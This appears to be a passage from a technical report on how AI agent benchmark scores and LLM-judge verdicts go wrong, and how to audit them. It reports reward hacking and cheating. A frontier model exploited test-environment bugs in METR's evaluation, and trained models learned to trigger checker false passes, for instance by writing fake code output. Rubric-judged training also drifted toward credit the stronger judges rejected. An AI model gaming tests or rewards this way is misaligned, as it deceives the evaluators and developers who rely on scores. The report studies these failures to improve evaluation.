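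Even an accurate label can mislead if it is incomplete. Shi and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at its default medium reasoning effort, whereas public leaderboards often use extra-high, and both scores could appear under the name "GPT-5.4". Some model names also refer to a preview version that the provider can change, so they recorded the dates of their runs along with the exact name.

The way the harness calls the model can also affect the score. Epoch AI cites a claim by the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on τ-bench through MiniMax's own API format than through the widely used OpenAI-style one. MiniMax has an interest in people using its format, but a gap that large would be worth checking before comparing the model with others.

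### Scaffolds and limits

On simple question-answering tests, prompts and sampling settings seem to matter less. Epoch AI varied both when testing gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, chance alone could produce differences of that size, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much.

Scaffolds have a larger effect on agent benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It doesn't say whether these are percentage points or relative changes. For a model that scores 60%, an 11% gain could mean a new score of 71% or about 67%.

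Shi and colleagues provide newer figures in percentage points. They built Harbor-Index, a set of 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks, and ran nine models once per task with each of two scaffolds. One was Terminus-2, which gives the agent only a command line. The other was a commercial coding agent, which came from the model's own developer for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and was Claude Code for the other six models. These were the five highest-scoring models:

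| Model | Commercial scaffold | Pass rate | Pass rate with Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 20.7% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 13.4% | 11.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Claude Code | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude Code | 6.1% | 8.5% |

These five models rank in the same order with either type of scaffold. But comparing GPT-5.5 on Terminus-2 with Claude Opus 4.8 on Claude Code would put Claude ahead, 20.7% to 19.5%. The differences are also small in absolute terms. GPT-5.5's gain of 8.5 points equals seven tasks, and with only one run per task, some of it could be luck.

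In a larger comparison of eight older models on 54 benchmarks, the choice of model mattered about five times as much as the choice of scaffold. The models ranged from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so we would expect large differences between them. The scaffold could still determine which of two models with similar ability scores higher.

Limits on time and steps can also change a score. Harbor-Index usually allows 1.2 times as long as the fastest leading model took, and 453 of its 1,476 runs ended without an answer when time ran out. Some of those agents might have succeeded with more time. *Coati* holds every agent to AndroidWorld's official limit of about ten steps for a simple task, although the published configurations of rival agents allow up to about 120. Most of the rivals' failures came from reaching the limit, so their scores partly measure how well they perform under a limit they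 weren't built for.

### Counting rules that change the result

With the runs and settings fixed, the score still depends on what the evaluator counts as a success. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating, such as exploiting bugs in the test environment, at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The result depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts:

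| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left it with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and its suite had few long tasks to begin with. According to The Decoder, a news site, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

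The choice of how to score cheating attempts would matter less in a simple average than in a time horizon. If 100 runs contain 60 honest passes, 25 honest failures and 15 cheating attempts, the average is 60% when cheating counts as failure, 70.6% when those runs are excluded, and 75% when cheating counts as success. A time horizon depends on the task length at which the success rate falls to one half. If a model passes most of the shorter tasks, a few verdicts on long ones can move that point a long way.

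None of the three rules suits every purpose. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable if the score should show what a model achieves without cheating, but the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. One model did so on many SWE-Bench Pro tasks after researchers blocked GitHub. The rule also depends on detection, because a cheating attempt that METR misses counts as a success.

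METR concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

A score can also change with the objective being measured, even when nobody cheats. *AgentEval* (2026) reports on 192 retail runs in which the agent had to process a return as part of a larger task. The agent completed the return in 187 runs (97.4%) but the whole task in only 177 (92.2%).

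Turning a measured quantity into a pass or fail loses information. Some Harbor-Index tasks ask the agent to speed up a program, and a run passes only if it roughly matches or beats the best result seen so far. A solution that just misses this threshold therefore scores the same as one that brings no improvement. A lower threshold can hide differences too. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) rescored ALE-Bench, whose tasks normally produce a contest score. The top ten agents had different contest scores but tied when scored only on whether they beat the median human. The researchers therefore recommend partial credit.

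They also found that neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ in score by less than the error in the benchmark's tests. Their order on the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of which agent is better.

### A range for runs that nobody can decide

Some runs have no reliable verdict because the records don't show what happened. Leaving them out assumes that they would have passed at the same rate as the others. An evaluator can avoid that assumption by reporting a range. If N runs include P supported passes and U that the records can't decide, then

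P / N ≤ true pass rate of these runs ≤ (P + U) / N

The lower end treats every undecided run as a failure and the upper end treats every one as a pass.

Suppose a system has 200 passes, 70 failures and 30 unknown outcomes. Its pass rate could be anywhere from 200/300 (66.7%), if every unknown is a failure, to 230/300 (76.7%), if every unknown is a pass. Dropping the unknowns gives 200/270, or 74.1%. A second system with 216 passes, 81 failures and 3 unknowns scores 72.7% when its unknowns are dropped, so it would rank below the first. But its range of 72.0% to 73.0% lies inside the first system's range, so the records don't show which did better.

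The same calculation works for tasks that never ran. Epoch AI notes that infrastructure problems limited OpenAI's tests of o3 and o4-mini to 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. If a model passed 334 of those 477, its reported score would be 70.0%, but its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

The range covers only the uncertainty from missing evidence. It doesn't include the uncertainty from testing a limited number of runs, which would add about 5 points in each direction in the 300-run example. It also assumes that the supported passes and failures are correct.

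Gao and Zhou (2026), in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, applied this method to stored runs from five benchmarks. They wrote a checklist for each case, based on the benchmark's own definition of success. They then labelled each record according to whether the stored evidence supported that claim, contradicted it or couldn't settle it:

| Benchmark | Reported score | Range the records support | Unknown | Conflicts |
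|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-bench, retail | 77.0% | 70.7% to 71.0% | 0.3% | 24 |
| AndroidWorld | 61.0% | 15.9% to 65.9% | 50.0% | 2 |
| AgentDojo | 80.7% | 63.7% to 80.3% | 16.7% | 4 |
| AppWorld | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0% | 0 |
| MiniWoB | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0% | 2 |

Chen summarises an audit of 300 retail records from τ³-bench. One record lacked evidence about the final state, and in 24 the benchmark's verdict conflicted with the recorded actions. The reported pass rate of 77.0% corresponds to 231 passes, but the evidence supported only 212. That is a drop of 19, so the 24 conflicts can't all be passes that became failures.

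The retail range is narrow and lies entirely below the reported score. Saving more data about each run would therefore help little, and the benchmark's maintainers should look at the conflicts, which include runs that passed although a required action had failed. A checklist can also be wrong, because one that requires a particular action might reject a run that reached the goal in another valid way.

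AndroidWorld has a different problem. The reported 61.0% is inside the range, but half of the records don't contain enough information to determine the outcome, often because nobody saved the phone's state after the run. The sample was also small, at 41 cases. Better logging would narrow the range, but nobody can predict where in the current range the score would fall.

A leaderboard can also leave a system unranked when too much evidence is missing. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in a benchmark of how well online shops work for AI agents. Of the 330 shops assessed with automated rules, only 115 had enough evidence to be ranked for at least one type of automated visitor. Those shops had a median score of about 90, but readers can infer little from that figure about the other 215.

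### What to publish beside a score

Few benchmarks give readers enough information to find these faults. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* assessed ten agent benchmarks. Eight didn't acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation, and none met all of the paper's reporting criteria. The faults in this section call for the following information:

| Possible fault | What a reader needs |
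|---|---|
| The harness misread a verdict | The evaluator's raw output and the share of reference solutions that pass |
| Failed calls changed the score | The number of runs started, rerun and dropped, and the rule for reruns |
| The label doesn't match the run | The exact model name, provider, reasoning setting, dates and token counts |
| The scaffold or a limit made the difference | The scaffold's version and the limits on time, steps and output |
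| The counting rule decided the result | The definition of success, and the score under other reasonable rules |
| The records leave some outcomes open | Separate counts of passes, failures and unknowns |
| Chance explains a small lead | The number of runs per task and an interval for the score |

Most of this fits in a short note. For the second system in the example above, the note could report that 216 of 300 runs passed, 81 failed and 3 were undecidable, that the harness restarted 11 runs after provider outages, and that cheating attempts counted as failures. A reader could then recalculate the score under a different rule.

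These counts can reveal a problem, but correcting it usually requires records of the runs. Chen could replay the τ-bench runs only because the harness had saved every tool call. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends publishing the evidence that logs often lack, such as screenshots and tool outputs, alongside the scores. It also recommends labeling each failure as due to the task or environment, the recorded evidence, the evaluator or the agent. Someone has to assign these labels and may get them wrong, but readers who have the records can check them.

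Shi and colleagues have published 793,698 runs from their large comparison, about 340 GB, with a checksum for each run so that readers can detect altered or damaged files. The archive keeps up to five recent runs for each combination of task, model and scaffold, while the paper's averages use three. Some of the extra runs are reruns from the researchers' audit. To reproduce an average exactly, a reader has to know which three runs went into it.

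## What happens when a system acts on its judge's reports

A wrong verdict distorts a score, and it does more damage when something acts on it. Im's safety gates, for example, ended a valid run because they read a digest that had lost the evidence. Many systems also use a judge's reports to revise their own work, in a repair loop:

1. The system writes an answer.
2. A judge reads the answer and reports any faults.
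3. The system revises the answer in response to the report, or leaves it alone if the judge found nothing wrong.
4. An independent program scores the result.

The judge that wrote a report can't be used to score the revision based on it. Suppose a user asks for a reply entirely in lowercase, but the judge hasn't been shown that request. The judge reports missing capitals, the system adds them, and the judge gives the revision a higher score although it is worse. A different judge with similar blind spots would make the same mistake, so Kumar and colleagues scored revisions without a judge. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studied this risk in essays that one language model both wrote and evaluated, comparing the model's scores with human ratings to see whether they diverged.

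### One round of revision on IFEval

Kumar and colleagues ran the loop on IFEval because a program can check its requirements. Two fairly small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, revised a total of 1,080 of their own responses, which had 1,664 constraints to meet. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The blind judge saw only the response, whereas in the researchers' earlier IFEval test it also had a list of possible constraint types. Before revision, the responses satisfied 84% of the constraints.

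| What the system received | Satisfied after one round | Constraints fixed | Constraints broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blind judge's report | 70% | 90 | 331 |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 98 | 56 |
| The informed judge's report | 88% | 128 | 64 |
| A perfect list of faults from the checker | 90% | about 111 | 13 |

Telling the system to revise without giving it a report is the important control, because it separates the effect of the report from the effect of a second attempt. The system still had the user's original instruction, so it could reread the requirements and correct some of its own mistakes.

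With the blind judge's reports, the system fixed about as many constraints as it did without any report, but it broke six times as many. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken constraints. It hadn't mentioned the other 146, which the system broke while changing something else, so a false complaint about one constraint can lead the system to break others.

The informed judge removed this harm, but it wasn't clearly better than no report. It beat plain revision by 1.3 percentage points on all the responses but trailed it by 1.1 points on the 300-response subset used for most of the further tests.

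### More rounds and hidden requirements

On that subset, the researchers repeated the loop with the blind judge for three rounds. The share of constraints satisfied fell from 85.1% to 73.1%, then 70.6%, then 68.3%. Most of the drop came in the first round, and the later rounds added smaller losses. Over the same three rounds, the system reached about 92.6% with the informed judge, 89.9% with only an instruction to revise and 93.1% with the perfect list.

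The informed judge's lead over plain revision depended on taking three samples of its report each time. With one sample, the system ended at 87.4%, below plain revision. A team that skips the repeated sampling to save money could lose that lead.

A judge that sees only the response is an extreme case, since most deployed judges also see the user's question. The requirements they miss are more often in a system prompt. For example, if the system prompt limits replies to 100 words, a judge that sees only the question and the reply might report that the reply lacks detail.

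To imitate this, the researchers had a language model rewrite each user's request without requirements such as format, length and keywords. The judge saw the rewritten request and the response. After one round, the share of constraints the system satisfied fell by 8.0 points (interval 4.1 to 11.9). It fixed 28 constraints and broke 66. The result was 13.9 points below plain revision. Two repeats gave losses of 8.0 and 8.4 points.

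This is the best evidence that the harm could occur in a deployed system, but it comes from one dataset, and the researchers added the test after their planned experiments. Giving the judge the topic of the request helped only a little.

### What made the reports harmful

Kumar and colleagues think the harm depends on how many of the judge's complaints are correct. The perfect list fits this explanation, because it contained only real faults and did best. But part of its advantage is built in, because the system is never told to revise a response that already meets every requirement.

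The other tests support the explanation less clearly. Telling the informed judge to check whether the response satisfied every constraint, rather than whether it was good, reduced the share of satisfied constraints it wrongly flagged from 55.3% to 40.5%, but the system's results didn't improve. In a comparison of report formats, the informed judge's free-text reports gave the same 5.9-point gain as plain revision, while a score from 1 to 5 gave a 3.6-point gain.

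Acting on fewer complaints also reduced the harm without removing it. When the system acted only on the blind judge's most severe complaint, it lost 3.8 points instead of 10.1. Showing the judge some of the constraints worked much better. The system lost 12.0 points when the judge saw none of them, gained 4.2 when it saw about 63% and gained 4.8 when it saw them all.

### Question answering, arithmetic and a second judge

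The researchers repeated the loop on 300 HaluEval questions and 300 GSM8K problems, where only Llama-3.1-8B revised its answers. On HaluEval, the blind judge saw the question and answer but not the supporting knowledge. On GSM8K, it saw the worked solution without the problem. They then ran all three loops again with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. These are the changes after one round, in percentage points:

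| What the system received | IFEval subset | HaluEval questions | GSM8K arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind report, Gemini 2.5 Flash | −12.0 | −3.7 | −3.7 |
| Blind report, Claude Haiku 4.5 | −9.2 | −7.3 | −3.7 |
| Informed report, Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.8 | +1.3 | −2.0 |
| Informed report, Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.1 | +15.7 | +5.7 |
| Only an instruction to revise | +5.9 | −3.0 | −19.3 |

On the HaluEval questions, the loss with the blind Gemini judge was almost the same as with plain revision, so its reports may have done no harm. The loss with the blind Haiku judge was larger, at 6.3 to 7.3 points in three runs, which suggests that its reports caused some of the loss.

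Plain revision, in which the system was told to revise without being told why, was the worst option on arithmetic and broke 69 of the system's 265 correct solutions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check a format rule by rereading the instruction, but has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation. It could still work through the problem again, so this may not be the whole explanation. The number of revisions may also matter, because the system leaves a solution alone when the judge finds no fault, whereas the plain-revision control presumably asked for a revision every time.

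The harm from blind reports appeared with both judges, although the GSM8K intervals for both reach zero. The benefit of informed reports depended much more on the judge. Even when Gemini saw the problem, its reports on arithmetic were often wrong, and the system acting on them fixed 23 solutions and broke 29.

On HaluEval, Haiku's informed reports helped more than the perfect fault report, which raised accuracy by only 4.7 points. The perfect report for this dataset indicates only that the answer is wrong, while a judge given the supporting knowledge can explain the mistake and may even reveal the right answer.

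### How well models use feedback

The arithmetic result resembles an older finding about models that review their own work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticise the answer and try again. GPT-4's score on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds. GPT-3.5 was more likely to change a right answer on GSM8K to a wrong one than to correct a wrong answer.

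Earlier studies had reported gains from the same method, but they used the correct answer to decide when to stop. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%. As with the perfect list on IFEval, some of that gain comes from not revising answers that were already correct.

Newer results are mixed. *FinLFQA* (2025), a benchmark of long answers to financial questions, reports that every model tested gave worse answers after revising them using only its own feedback. Feedback from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model helped a 3-billion-parameter one but not a 1-billion-parameter one. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), however, found that a self-critique step improved revision in most settings and made few right answers wrong. Self-correction can work with some methods, so the 2023 result doesn't apply to every current system.

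Programs can provide more reliable feedback. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) gave four models their error messages and failed tests on 32 hard coding problems, and all four did much better than on a single attempt. Some of this gain may come from the extra attempts, especially since the researchers chose problems that models had often failed.

Models sometimes fail to fix their work even when the feedback is complete and correct. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models up to eight revisions on writing tasks, such as reaching an exact word count while keeping certain phrases. After each revision, a program listed every remaining fault. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

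The two models that revised IFEval responses for Kumar and colleagues were in between, with 75.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 43.2% for Qwen3 14B. This may be why the perfect list raised the IFEval result only from 84% to 90%. Jiang and colleagues also gave different models the same first draft, and large gaps remained, so worse first drafts don't fully explain the weaker models' results.

It is unclear how the strongest models would respond to a blind judge. A model that follows correct reports well might follow false ones just as well, or it might detect a conflict between a report and the user's instruction. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) reports a related test in which models were always told that their answer was wrong, or always that it was right. Results fell by an average of 7.6% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 2.6% on GPQA-Diamond. But models can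 learn to ignore a fixed message more easily than a specific, plausible complaint.

### Why training is a different case

Developers also use evaluators to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, an evaluator gives each one a reward, and training makes answers like the higher-rewarded ones more likely. Kumar and colleagues compare their repair loops with this process, but they didn't train a model. None of the training studies below compares the same judge with and without the source material, so any effect of the judge's blindness on training is an inference.

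There is also a reason to expect different results. Many current methods compare each answer with the others written for the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and a positive Aᵢ makes similar answers more likely. Suppose two of four answers are right and the judge fails all four. Every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that question. In a repair loop, the same judge would send all four answers back for revision, and the system might introduce errors into the two right ones.

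In a repair loop, false fails are therefore a direct danger, while false passes mostly leave existing faults in place. In training, false passes can be more dangerous because they reward wrong answers.

If the evaluator's errors are random, they mainly weaken the signal. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), describes the remaining signal as

J = 1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate

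Youden's J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. Gemini's LLM-AggreFact scores of 0.575 without the document and 0.795 with it correspond to J values of 0.15 and 0.59. If the errors were purely random, a model trained on the verdicts made without the document would learn roughly a quarter as fast as one trained on the verdicts made with it. But the errors of a judge without the document aren't random, since it can repeatedly pass an invented price that sounds plausible.

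Several experiments confirm that training can tolerate considerable random error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best score on a coding task was 0.892 with false-pass and false-fail rates of 5%, 0.869 with both at 30%, and still 0.781 with both at 50%, where the verdict is random. Much of these scores may therefore reflect what the model could already do. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that correcting for the error rates improves training, but their method treats the errors as random and does not account for patterns that the model can learn to exploit.

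### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums while adding faults to an otherwise perfect checker. Random errors and consistent false fails mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected one answer format, for example, the model learned to use another.

Consistent false passes were much worse. When the checker passed every answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word. Its arithmetic was still mostly correct, but its accuracy stopped improving too soon. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and invent its output. In one case it gave −33.054 for a sum whose answer was 79.637. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared to 85.6% with a sound checker.

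The fault rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. A rare false pass can become common once the model learns how to trigger it. Egashira and colleagues chose these faults because they were easy to control, so the experiments show what can happen but don't measure how often it happens with real evaluators.

Real judges can fail in a similar way. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model learned that its judge approved a generic opening, and 94% of its outputs became just "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge passed.

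Less obvious errors can grow during training too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. A judge rewarded each answer for the criteria it met, and three stronger models checked the judge's decisions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward kept rising while the stronger models' scores levelled off. The share of newly credited medical criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%.

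With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. Both had the answer and the criteria, so missing evidence didn't cause these errors.

A more accurate judge couldn't fix the criteria. Gupta and Joshi report that even after training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, language models that compared whole answers without the criteria preferred the original model to the trained one on 78.4% of prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the trained model's answers were more complete than the original's but less accurate and less concise. All these comparisons treat language models as the better evaluators, and those models may also have faults.

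Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a model worse than it was at the start, while judges at 92% or more improved it. This isn't a general threshold. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the stronger models on only 75.8% of the science criteria, yet the scores the stronger models gave the trained model still rose somewhat before levelling off.

The evidence from training is also narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. In one case, random rewards raised a Qwen model's mathematics score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. An improvement during training is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator was right. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that trained agents with faulty evaluators, so the results may not apply to an agent that changes files or databases.

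A developer can watch for exploitation by adding a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the same answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. A growing gap between their scores suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge, while a constant gap may only mean that one judge is more generous. But if neither judge sees the source material, both may reward the same unsupported claims, and the gap may stay small.

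## How to compare the judge's input with what the evaluated system received

An auditor can look for evidence missing from the judge's input by comparing that input with everything the evaluated system received. This can reveal evidence that no judge received, which comparing two judges can't do. The procedure below makes this comparison and then tests whether the differences change any verdicts. It combines published experiments with ordinary software practice, but the procedure as a whole is a proposal with no track record.

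| Step | What the auditor does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves the exact input of every call to the evaluated system and to the judge | Guerra and colleagues call for evaluations to report what each judge sees; saving the system's side too is an addition |
| 2 | Marks each field as identical, shortened, summarised, absent or added | Assembled for this procedure |
| 3 | Lists the evidence each scoring criterion needs and checks that it arrived | Assembled for this procedure |
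| 4 | Plants faults that only one field can reveal | Adapted from fault injection into checkers |
| 5 | Judges the same items with and without each missing field | Published experiments by Kumar and colleagues |
| 6 | Replaces a field with the same field from another item | A published control by Kumar and colleagues |

### Saving both inputs

The harness should save each request as sent, after code has filled in the template and cut whatever was too long. The request includes the system prompt, messages, tool descriptions, images, model name and settings. For agents, the harness should save every call, because some scaffolds drop early messages to save space, and the last request may then lack something the agent read earlier and acted on.

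A saved request shows what left the harness, but a provider can still drop part of it, as Epoch AI found with a reasoning setting. To check whether every field arrives in full, the auditor can end each one with a different random code and ask the judge to repeat the codes. A code missing from the reply suggests that the field was cut off before it reached the judge, although the judge may have overlooked the code.

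Existing tools can do part of this work. Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, logs evaluation runs, and Inspect Scout and Docent help search and analyse transcripts. What ends up in a log can depend on the version and settings, so the auditor should test the installation in use. One way is to put random codes in the system prompt, a tool description, a long tool result and the judge's rubric, run a single item, and search the stored log for each code. If a code is missing, the auditor can't use the log to compare that field.

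In Im's trace format, a gate or a database write counts as executed only if its entry points to evidence, such as a tool call or a saved file. The rule is worth copying because it lets a reader check the entry without trusting the log's label.

The saved inputs also show whether the evaluated system had a fair chance. Kumar and colleagues gave two models 500 HaluEval questions with different supporting material:

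| Material given to the model | Llama-3.1-8B, share correct | Claude Haiku 4.5, share correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 44.6% |
| Another question's material | 20.0% | 20.4% |
| A random half of the right material | 78.0% | 81.2% |
| All of the right material | 92.6% | 94.8% |

If a retrieval fault gave either model the wrong passages, that model would look far worse than it is. Even a judge with all the correct information would mark its answers wrong, so the cause would be visible only in the system's saved input.

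### Marking each field

A judge's input is often one long block of text, so the auditor has to search it for each piece of the system's input. A short program can do most of the sorting:

```
for name, text in fields_the_system_received:
    if text in judge_prompt:
        mark(name, "identical")
    elif longest_shared_passage(text, judge_prompt) > 100:  # characters
        mark(name, "shortened")
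    else:
        mark(name, "absent or summarised")   # a person decides which

# A person then reads the rest of judge_prompt
# and marks anything the system never received as "added".
```

The limit of 100 characters is arbitrary. Short messages such as "yes" will match by accident, so the program should compare those by their position in the conversation.

In the airline task, for example, suppose the policy sets a $50 fee for moving a booking and allows payment by gift card, and the booking record shows whether the fare allows changes. The agent moves the booking to Friday and charges $50 to a gift card.

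| Field | In the agent's run | In the judge's input | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The whole document | Nothing | Absent |
| Tool descriptions | Twelve tools | Nothing | Absent |
| Customer's messages | Six messages | "The customer asks for Friday and accepts the fee" | Summarised |
| Booking record | 2,000 characters, with the fare conditions at the end | The first 600 characters | Shortened |
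| Result of the change | Friday flight, $50 charged to a gift card | The same text | Identical |
| Agent's last message | "Your flight is now on Friday" | The same text | Identical |
| Reference end state | Nothing | Friday flight, $50 charged to a credit card | Added |

This table doesn't yet show which differences matter. For that, the auditor goes through the scoring criteria and writes down what a careful person would need to decide each one:

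| Criterion | Evidence needed | Did it arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent booked the right flight | The customer's request and the result of the change | Yes, if the summary is accurate |
| The last message is true | The message and the result of the change | Yes |
| The fee is right | The $50 rule and the amount charged | Only the amount |
| The fare allowed a change | The fare conditions | No |
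| The customer agreed before the charge | The customer's words and the order of events | Only a summary that omits the order |
| The payment method was allowed | The policy's list of methods and the method charged | Only the method, beside a reference that shows a different one |

The judge's input has enough information to score the first two criteria, but for the others the judge has to guess or rely on the summary. It may well guess wrong about the payment method, because the reference suggests that the customer should have paid by credit card. The missing tool descriptions don't matter here because none of these criteria depends on them.

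To close these gaps, the harness can add the policy's rules on fees and payment to the judge's input, raise the length limit for booking records, and include the customer's actual messages. It can also label the reference as one acceptable outcome or remove the payment method from it.

### Planting faults that one field reveals

The criteria table is a prediction about what the judge will miss. To test it, the auditor takes a run that is entirely correct and changes one thing, so that the run becomes wrong and only one field shows why:

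| Change to the stored run | Field that reveals the fault | Expected result with the input above |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's fee becomes $75 | Policy | The judge misses it |
| The fare conditions become "no changes allowed" | End of the booking record | The judge misses it |
| The customer's "yes, go ahead" becomes "let me think about it" | Customer's messages | Depends on the new summary |
| The result shows a Thursday flight | Result of the change | The judge catches it |

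The harness must then rebuild the judge's input from the altered run. If the auditor edited the judge's prompt by hand, the test would skip the code that may be losing the evidence.

The Thursday flight is a control because the judge does receive its evidence. If the judge still misses it, more evidence won't fix the problem. If the judge catches the $75 fee without seeing the policy, it may be guessing, or the edit may have left a clue somewhere else.

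Such clues are easy to leave by accident. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, a benchmark of methods for auditing agents, set five conditions for a planted fault:

- It matches a documented kind of failure.
- A trivial check can't find it from traces left by the editing.
- Altered and clean runs look alike statistically.
- The label doesn't depend on any detection method.
- People confirm that it is a real fault.

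Neither of the researchers' two sets of planted faults met all five conditions. In the first, they changed which earlier step a later one depended on. This broke a pattern that every clean run follows, so a check for that break found the faults perfectly. The second set avoided this problem by changing values in τ-bench runs, but it was still undecided whether the set met three of the conditions, and people had not yet validated the faults. The researchers therefore used both sets only as diagnostics.

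They found a similar clue in data they hadn't planted. In one part of the benchmark, the task is to identify which of an agent's declared permissions it doesn't need. In one of the six data sources, the needed permission always came first, so a rule that flagged every permission except the first found all 510 unneeded ones without a mistake.

In the airline audit, the auditor can guard against this by making harmless edits to other runs, such as adding a new baggage allowance to the policy. If the judge flags those runs too, it is reacting to the editing or to the longer prompt.

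### Judging with and without each field

The auditor then restores the missing fields without changing anything else in the prompt and reruns the judge on the same items. Restoring one field at a time can miss a problem if a criterion needs two of them. Suppose the judge's prompt lacks both the policy, which waives the fee for gold members, and the part of the booking record that shows the membership level. Restoring either one alone wouldn't help the judge, so the auditor should also start from the complete input and remove one field at a time.

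Because the same items go through both versions, the results come in pairs, and McNemar's test is the usual way to compare them. Kumar and colleagues applied it to 562 errors that annotators had marked in 400 RAGTruth answers:

| | Blind judge found it | Blind judge missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed judge found it | 341 | 173 | 514 |
| Informed judge missed it | 25 | 23 | 48 |
| Total | 366 | 196 | 562 |

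The judges had the same result on 364 errors, which don't help to separate them. McNemar's test uses only the 198 on which they differed. If the source made no difference, each of those would be as likely to favour one judge as the other, like a coin toss, and about 99 would fall on each side. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 173 to 25 is less than 1 in 10²⁷. The size of the effect is

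gain = (173 − 25) / 562 = 148 / 562 = 0.263.

The test treats every error as independent, although one answer can contain several. The researchers therefore resampled whole answers to calculate the interval, which was 0.219 to 0.307.

An audit with far fewer items can still be informative. If restoring a field improves 12 verdicts on planted faults and worsens 2, the two-sided p-value is about 0.013. A split of 5 to 1 gives about 0.22, so it could easily be due to chance.

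The auditor also has to run the same comparison on sound items, because a judge that flagged everything would find every planted fault and show a large gain on the test above.

In the final control, the judge receives the same field from another item, matched for type and length. In the airline audit, this could be another customer's booking record. If the wrong record improves the results as much as the right one does, the improvement didn't come from the evidence. On RAGTruth, a wrong document raised both the share of errors found and the false alarms, so the auditor needs both figures here too.

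### Checking the audit's own scoring

The gain of 0.263 depends on the small language model that matched the judges' complaints to the marked errors. Kumar and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, which gave credit only if a complaint quoted some of the marked words. Under that rule, the gain was −0.028 (p = 0.076).

The stricter rule favours a judge that quotes a lot. The blind judge quoted most of the text, so its quotations overlapped the marked words whether or not its complaints were right. As a result, the rule credited it with finding 95% of the errors, compared with 92% for the informed judge. This is a good reason to prefer the language model's matching, but it doesn't show that the model matched correctly.

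In the first of two tests, the researchers paired complaints with marked errors from different items, so no match could be right. The model accepted none of 298 such pairs from FRANK and 3 of 300 from RAGTruth. This test wouldn't catch a model that matches a complaint to an error in a different sentence of the same answer.

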